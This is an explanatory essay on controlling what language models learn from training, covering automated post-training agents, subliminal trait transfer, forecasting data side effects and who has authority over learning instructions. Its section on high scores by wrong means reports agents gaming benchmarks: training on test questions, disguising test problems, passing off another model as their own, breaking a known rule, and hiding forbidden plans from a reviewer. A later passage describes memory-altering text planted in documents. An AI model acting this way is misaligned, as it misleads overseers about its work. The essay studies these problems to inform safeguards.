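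Newer agents are considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% when it trained Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version of that model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improve results by organising an agent's workflow or its search for data. It also describes a way to generate practice tasks that developers can use to train agents to do post-training.

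### High scores by the wrong means

PostTrainBench told agents in its prompt not to train on test data, alter the evaluation program or start from any model except the one provided. A separate AI judge inspected the code from each run, and runs that broke the rules received the base model's score. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent, for contaminated training data in 12 of 84 runs.

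Some violations were crude. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times in the training set. Another failed at training several times, then submitted the official post-trained model as its own work. Other violations were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 put test problems into a training script and changed the function names. In another run, it studied which test items its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures.

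The agents usually knew the rules. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. More than four hours later, when its model was still producing garbled text, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window. If so, the usual weakness of output control also affected the agent running the training.

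Explicit prohibitions seem to help. In a small experiment, *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed four rules against specific kinds of cheating from the PostTrainBench prompt. The agents then cheated in four out of five runs, in several cases by training on the test set. The prompt still asked them to do well on the benchmark, but that request had never fully expressed what the researchers wanted.

A judge can't be relied on to catch all the cheating. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the PostTrainBench team had to audit its leaderboard again after agents cheated. The paper also tested how well language models find cheating in complete records of AI research runs, and every model missed some of it.

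### Ten failures and their measures

Anthropic has tried having AI agents remove an unwanted behaviour while leaving the rest of the model alone, a task closer to a learning instruction. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human involvement. In a related project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

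The most detailed study is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures and defined each as a specific behaviour. Deception, for example, meant saying, under pressure, something the model knows is false. For each failure, they picked a small open model that clearly showed it.

The agents received written briefings on what to fix. Under the one on hallucination, a model answering from a document should claim only what the document supports, stick to a correct verdict when pressed, and still be useful. The briefing also listed the benchmarks that would determine the score, gave the model's current result on each, and included hints on how to improve it, but it contained none of the test questions.

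Each failure had three to five such benchmarks. For a benchmark b, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

If the share of faithful answers rises from 0.58 to 0.79, the training has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. To limit side effects, Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

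Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

Most of the 1,601 methods were variations on published techniques. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best method against deception took the model's answer to a neutrally worded question and trained the model to give the same answer under pressure. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict everything in its prompt, so the agent paired false premises with true ones that were worded the same way and that the model had to accept. These pairs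 serve the same purpose as the near-scope prompts in C3PO, but an agent designed them.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose to test further also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than the original model in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent scenarios for another and judge its behaviour.

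In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best data set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

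### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

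These figures overstate the difference in ability. The human researchers submitted written proposals, which Chen and colleagues implemented without letting the researchers see the results and revise their ideas. The agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure. Their best score is also partly luck, because the highest of 150 noisy measurements tends to be too high. A human idea that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, and its author couldn't fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both avoided such damage and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

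The best human idea on deception and the agents' best method were built on the same idea, training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from testing and refinement. Another experiment supports this. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers, so a developer can afford a great deal of testing.

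### What the score leaves out

The check on side effects was weaker than it sounds because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points in the models' instruction-following scores. Those scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed the check. No single drop was conclusive, but a decline in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. The check would also have missed any loss in abilities outside the three tests, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

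A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the 39 became a reported method. Opus 4.6 cheated at a much higher rate in PostTrainBench, though the tasks and safeguards were different.

Even an honest agent's results depend on how they are measured. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalise, so choosing several varied benchmarks was an important part of the instruction. People chose the benchmarks and inspected sample questions and answers from each one before accepting it. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's later title drops "reliably" and adds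 "well-characterized", which describes the agents' abilities more fairly.

Many learning instructions concern things that nobody has characterised so well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people can't easily judge an agent's work, optimisation concentrates the agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The clinic's doctors could write test questions about doses fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to test whether a model recognises that a call has turned serious. They could ask the agent to write that test too, much as Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL's model might write its own questions. The agent's reading of the instruction would then determine both what the model learns and whether it passes, so a misreading could go undetected.

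## What would dependable control over learning require?

If an AI agent misreads a learning instruction and also writes its own test, the error is hard to catch. But developers can be wrong about what a model has learned even when they run the training and tests themselves. Experiments so far suggest what developers would need before they could rely on a learning instruction.

### Knowing the unwanted lesson in advance

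Most of the methods start from a description of the unwanted lesson. An instruction can instead name only what to learn, as many of GNM's do, but someone still has to think of which unwanted lessons to test for. This is difficult when nothing in the data reveals them.

The clearest case is subliminal learning, which passed on a love of owls through lists of numbers in one of the inoculation experiments. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that said it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of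 the remaining answers without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

A theorem from the original work helps to explain how numbers can carry a preference. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, it shows that one small enough step of gradient descent on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the student's weights are θ₀ and the teacher's are θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap of this change with δ is

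⟨ηJᵀJδ, δ⟩ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

This is never negative, whether x is a list of numbers or anything else. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. It also applies only loosely to the cat example, because a teacher that is only prompted has the same weights as the student.

Preferences can also pass from teacher to student through data other than numbers. Egan and colleagues transmitted animal preferences through lists of names, colours and minerals, and through summaries of news stories. The summaries passed on a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not pass on a preference for giraffes. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when they contradicted the preference. *Cross-Trait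 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also produce related traits in the student, so a developer who knows what the teacher prefers may still not know what to look for in the student.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their tests, it depended on the rank of the adapter: a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Cloud and Le's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model. So it is still unclear whether the effect occurs only with adapters.

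This matters for learning instructions because several of the methods, including context distillation and C3PO, train a model on text from a copy of itself. The clinic's transcripts come from nurses, so they shouldn't carry a model's traits. But if the doctors had a copy of the model paraphrase the calls to remove patients' names, the new transcripts could carry whatever preferences that copy had, and someone who read them would see only accurate paraphrases.

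Tan and colleagues could block the preference for owls only with requests that mentioned owls, and they call even that result preliminary. To write such a request, a developer would have to know which animal to name, and with that knowledge could test for the preference directly.

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write data sets for several tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher has a trait, it should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills differ from task to task. Write Δ_j for the change in weights from data set j, Δ̄ for the average change, and S for the matrix that records how the changes vary and covary across data sets. The estimated direction of the trait is

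û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

When the directions vary independently, the estimate divides the average change along each direction by the variance along that direction. Suppose three data sets change the model's weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill direction. The average change is five times as large along the skill direction, but the variance is 10.7 there and only 0.02 along the trait direction. The estimate therefore gives the skill a coefficient of 5/10.7, or 0.47, and the trait 1/0.02, or 50.

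When Egan and colleagues removed the estimated direction from an adapter trained on another task, the animal preference disappeared and the model still did the task well. When they applied the same correction at five to eight times the strength, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This would reveal the trait to a developer who did not suspect it. However, the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues have tested it only on animal preferences, using small adapters on one 7-billion-parameter model.

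### Predicting what a data set will teach

STIFLE has to train several models before it can find anything. Predicting the effect from the data alone would take less compute, but people are not good at this. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a real case, reported by Anthropic, in which a data set meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. They collected 6,575 small data sets with side effects of this kind. One consists of everyday questions and answers that a model judged as natural as real training data. A different model, trained on this data set, apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

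Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of these data sets and, for each, pick a behaviour it would produce from a list of eight. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random choice would have scored 50%, because many of the data sets produced several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but this overstates its ability, because when it missed the behaviour that a data set was designed to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the data sets also produced. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

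Ye and colleagues looked for data sets that would surprise a reader, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. Many of the effects are small, and some didn't recur when the team repeated the training. But 72% of the data sets had the intended effect on all five of the other models tested.

Predicting whether a particular failure will occur seems harder. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters a model, a data set and a named failure, such as deception, and asked for the probability that training would make the failure meaningfully more common. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models prompted with the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

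Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that scored 0.80 on models and data it hadn't seen. An AI auditor searches the data set and reports any corrupting patterns. A simple statistical model then combines four numbers: how often the failure emerges after training in general, how coherently the data push towards it, how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the untrained model already shows it. The forecast depends mostly on the third number. This is encouraging because a warning based on that number might not require anyone to name the failure. Chen and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

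*From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts how training data will affect a model from the model's internal representations of that data. For one data set, it predicted that a model would express a preference for pandas 23% of the time, and after training the model did so 63% of the time. That is a large error, but checks of the data's keywords and meaning had predicted no effect. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which data sets need a closer look.

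### Telling selective learning from learning less

Suppose the developer has named the unwanted lesson, and a new method makes the unwanted behaviour less common. The method may have separated the unwanted lesson from the intended one, or it may just have weakened the training. The figures in this table are invented.

| Training | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour in plain training at the same level of wanted behaviour |
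|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Method A | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| Method B | 85% | 10% | 75% |

Method A halves the unwanted behaviour, but that figure alone is misleading because stopping plain training early gives the same results. The last column comes from *checkpoints*, copies of the model that the developer saves during plain training. The checkpoint that showed the wanted behaviour 45% of the time showed the unwanted behaviour 40% of the time. Method B has almost all of the wanted behaviour, and a plain checkpoint at that level shows the unwanted behaviour 75% of the time.

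In general, let w and u be the rates of wanted and unwanted behaviour after training with the method, and let w₀(t) and u₀(t) be the rates after t steps of plain training. The developer finds the step t* at which w₀(t*) = w, and calculates

G = u₀(t*) − u

G is 0 for method A and 65 percentage points for method B. A ratio of the two behaviours can't replace this comparison, because a model may learn them at different speeds. If plain training had taught the unwanted behaviour late, the checkpoint at 45% might show it only 15% of the time. Method A would then have a G of −25 and would be worse than stopping early. If plain training had taught the unwanted behaviour first, the same checkpoint might show it 70% of the time, and method A would have a positive G and be better than stopping early.

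Many of the published results don't allow this comparison. In the experiment with "evil" advice in capital letters, steering lowered the "evil" score by nearly two thirds and the share of capitals by about half, which suggests some selectivity. But a model trained only until half of its text was in capitals might have had a similar "evil" score.

Inoculation raises the same doubt. In realistic reward hacks, the code looks like an honest attempt but contains a hidden fallback for the known tests. When models were trained on such hacks, inoculating with short requests for reward hacking left most of the wider misalignment in place, while a much longer request, adapted from the prompt that had produced the data, removed it. The long request may have worked because it described the behaviour more exactly, or because such a long and unusual prompt made the model learn less of everything, including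 the coding. To test these explanations, a developer could plot wanted against unwanted learning for each request, and include a control prompt that is as long as the long request but doesn't describe the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues included controls like these when they used their forecasts to filter harmful examples out of a public collection of conversations. Removing half of the examples at random didn't help, and on three of four models it produced the most misalignment of any approach they compared, so having less data doesn't by itself explain the filter's improvement. However, the filter was not consistently better than randomly removing the same number of examples as it had. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the filter's advantage over using all the data was within the margin of error.

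Comparing methods at a single checkpoint can also be misleading. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured traits throughout fine-tuning and found sudden spikes and reversals. If the matching checkpoint falls on a spike, almost any method will look selective, so the comparison should use the whole curve and several training runs. The paper's defence penalises a type of Kullback–Leibler divergence during training, and works better early in training than late. It preserved most of the improvement on the task, but a stronger penalty suppressed more of both the trait and the task learning.

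### Finding lessons that are stored but not shown

Even method B's 10% might be too low, because the result depends on how the developer prompted the model. Conditional misalignment is one reason, and subliminal learning is an extreme example. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested the model only with the default prompt would have concluded that it had learned to avoid wolves.

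Plain facts can be hidden in the same way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries, using identical sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." One copy had already been trained on other capitals only in sentences of this form, while the other had been trained on them in five forms, including questions and commands. After the identical training, both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy never gave the right answer and the second gave it 97.7% of the time.

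The first copy had learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the hidden state from the successful prompt, its accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. A random replacement of the same size had no effect. Training on the facts for four times as long didn't help either.

The clinic's model might therefore fail to answer "Old dose for fever:" but still complete "The old dose for fever is". The tests have to vary the prompt in more than one place. In the experiment with capitals, the last few words before the answer mattered most, and 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start made no difference. In the experiment with wolves, the system prompt at the start mattered most. Changing only the topic of a question, as many tests do, would miss both effects.

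No list of prompts is complete, so developers can also retrain the model briefly on the excluded material. If the model has kept part of the lesson, it should relearn it faster than a model that never saw it. With n for the number of examples needed to reach a given score, a simple measure is

savings = 1 − n_tested / n_never

Savings near 0 mean that the tested model has no head start, and savings near 1 mean that it has kept almost everything. The biology experiment with gradient routing had savings of about 0. *Unlearning*, which suppresses the knowledge after training, gave savings of about 0.86 (1 − 13/92, with both figures in millions of tokens). Before retraining, a model that has unlearned something can look the same as one that never learned it.

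A stricter test for the clinic would retrain the model on some of the old doses and then ask it about others. A model that was never trained on the transcripts should be unable to recover the doses missing from the retraining data, unless they follow a pattern or it learned them in pre-training. The test therefore needs a second model trained without the excluded material for comparison, which takes little compute for an adapter but a great deal for a large model trained from scratch.

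Measurements inside the model can help when neither prompts nor retraining give a clear answer. Replacing the hidden state showed that the capitals were stored even though one form of the question failed completely, and exaggerating STIFLE's correction revealed a trait without any questions about animals. Nief and colleagues found that a subliminal preference could depend on what the adapter does at a single word. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of it disappeared when they switched the adapter off only there. The measurement should be one that training didn't use, since training on a measurement can make it unreliable. A negative result is still weak evidence that a lesson is absent, because these methods find a lesson only if it has roughly the form that researchers expect.

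### Authority over learning instructions

All of these tests assume everyone agrees on what the instruction means. But a doctor might write "Learn from our nurses, but don't pick up bad habits," and somebody has to decide whether a brisk manner on the phone is a bad habit. In C3PO, GPT-4 makes such decisions when it writes the near-scope prompts, and users never see them. When a system misreads an ordinary prompt, the user can see the mistake in the reply and correct it in the next message, but a misread learning instruction affects every later conversation, often with people who don't know the instruction existed. So before training, the system should state its interpretation and show a few borderline cases, such as a nurse who cuts a worried patient short to transfer the call faster.

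Several people may also have a say. The doctors want a model that ignores the old doses, and the historian wants one that learns them. If both give instructions to the same system, the order can decide the outcome, because in general

U(U(θ, I₁, D), I₂, D) ≠ U(U(θ, I₂, D), I₁, D)

The later instruction may prevail simply because it came later, or the model may learn only part of each. Separate adapters or memories for the doctors and the historian would solve this conflict, but they wouldn't help if two doctors disagreed about an assistant that serves the same patients. In that case someone needs the authority to decide, and the system must record who gave each instruction and which update it produced, so that the clinic can reverse an update if the wrong person gave the instruction.

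A system that reads email, web pages or patients' messages will also eventually read text that looks like an instruction about what to remember. If a chatbot follows such text, the damage usually ends with the conversation, but a change to lasting memory can affect other users months later, when nobody can see where it came from. GNM reads the instruction and the document in one pass through the same network, so any difference in authority between them has to be learned in training.

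A label in the text is not a safe way to mark authority. The model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained relied on a tag even when other evidence contradicted it, so anyone who could copy such a tag would gain the same influence. It would be safer if the software accepted learning instructions only from authorized people, through a channel that text in documents can't enter, and held back updates from untrusted text until someone had reviewed them.

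Reviewing the text is not enough if another model wrote it, because faithful paraphrases can carry a trait that no reader would notice. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data come from and testing the model that generated them. For the clinic, this would mean recording which model paraphrased each transcript as well as which nurse took the call.

Authority over the instruction is also of little use if the learner works against it, because a model can affect what it learns in training. The people giving the instruction therefore need evidence that the learner is cooperating, and that evidence should come from tests the learner neither wrote nor graded.
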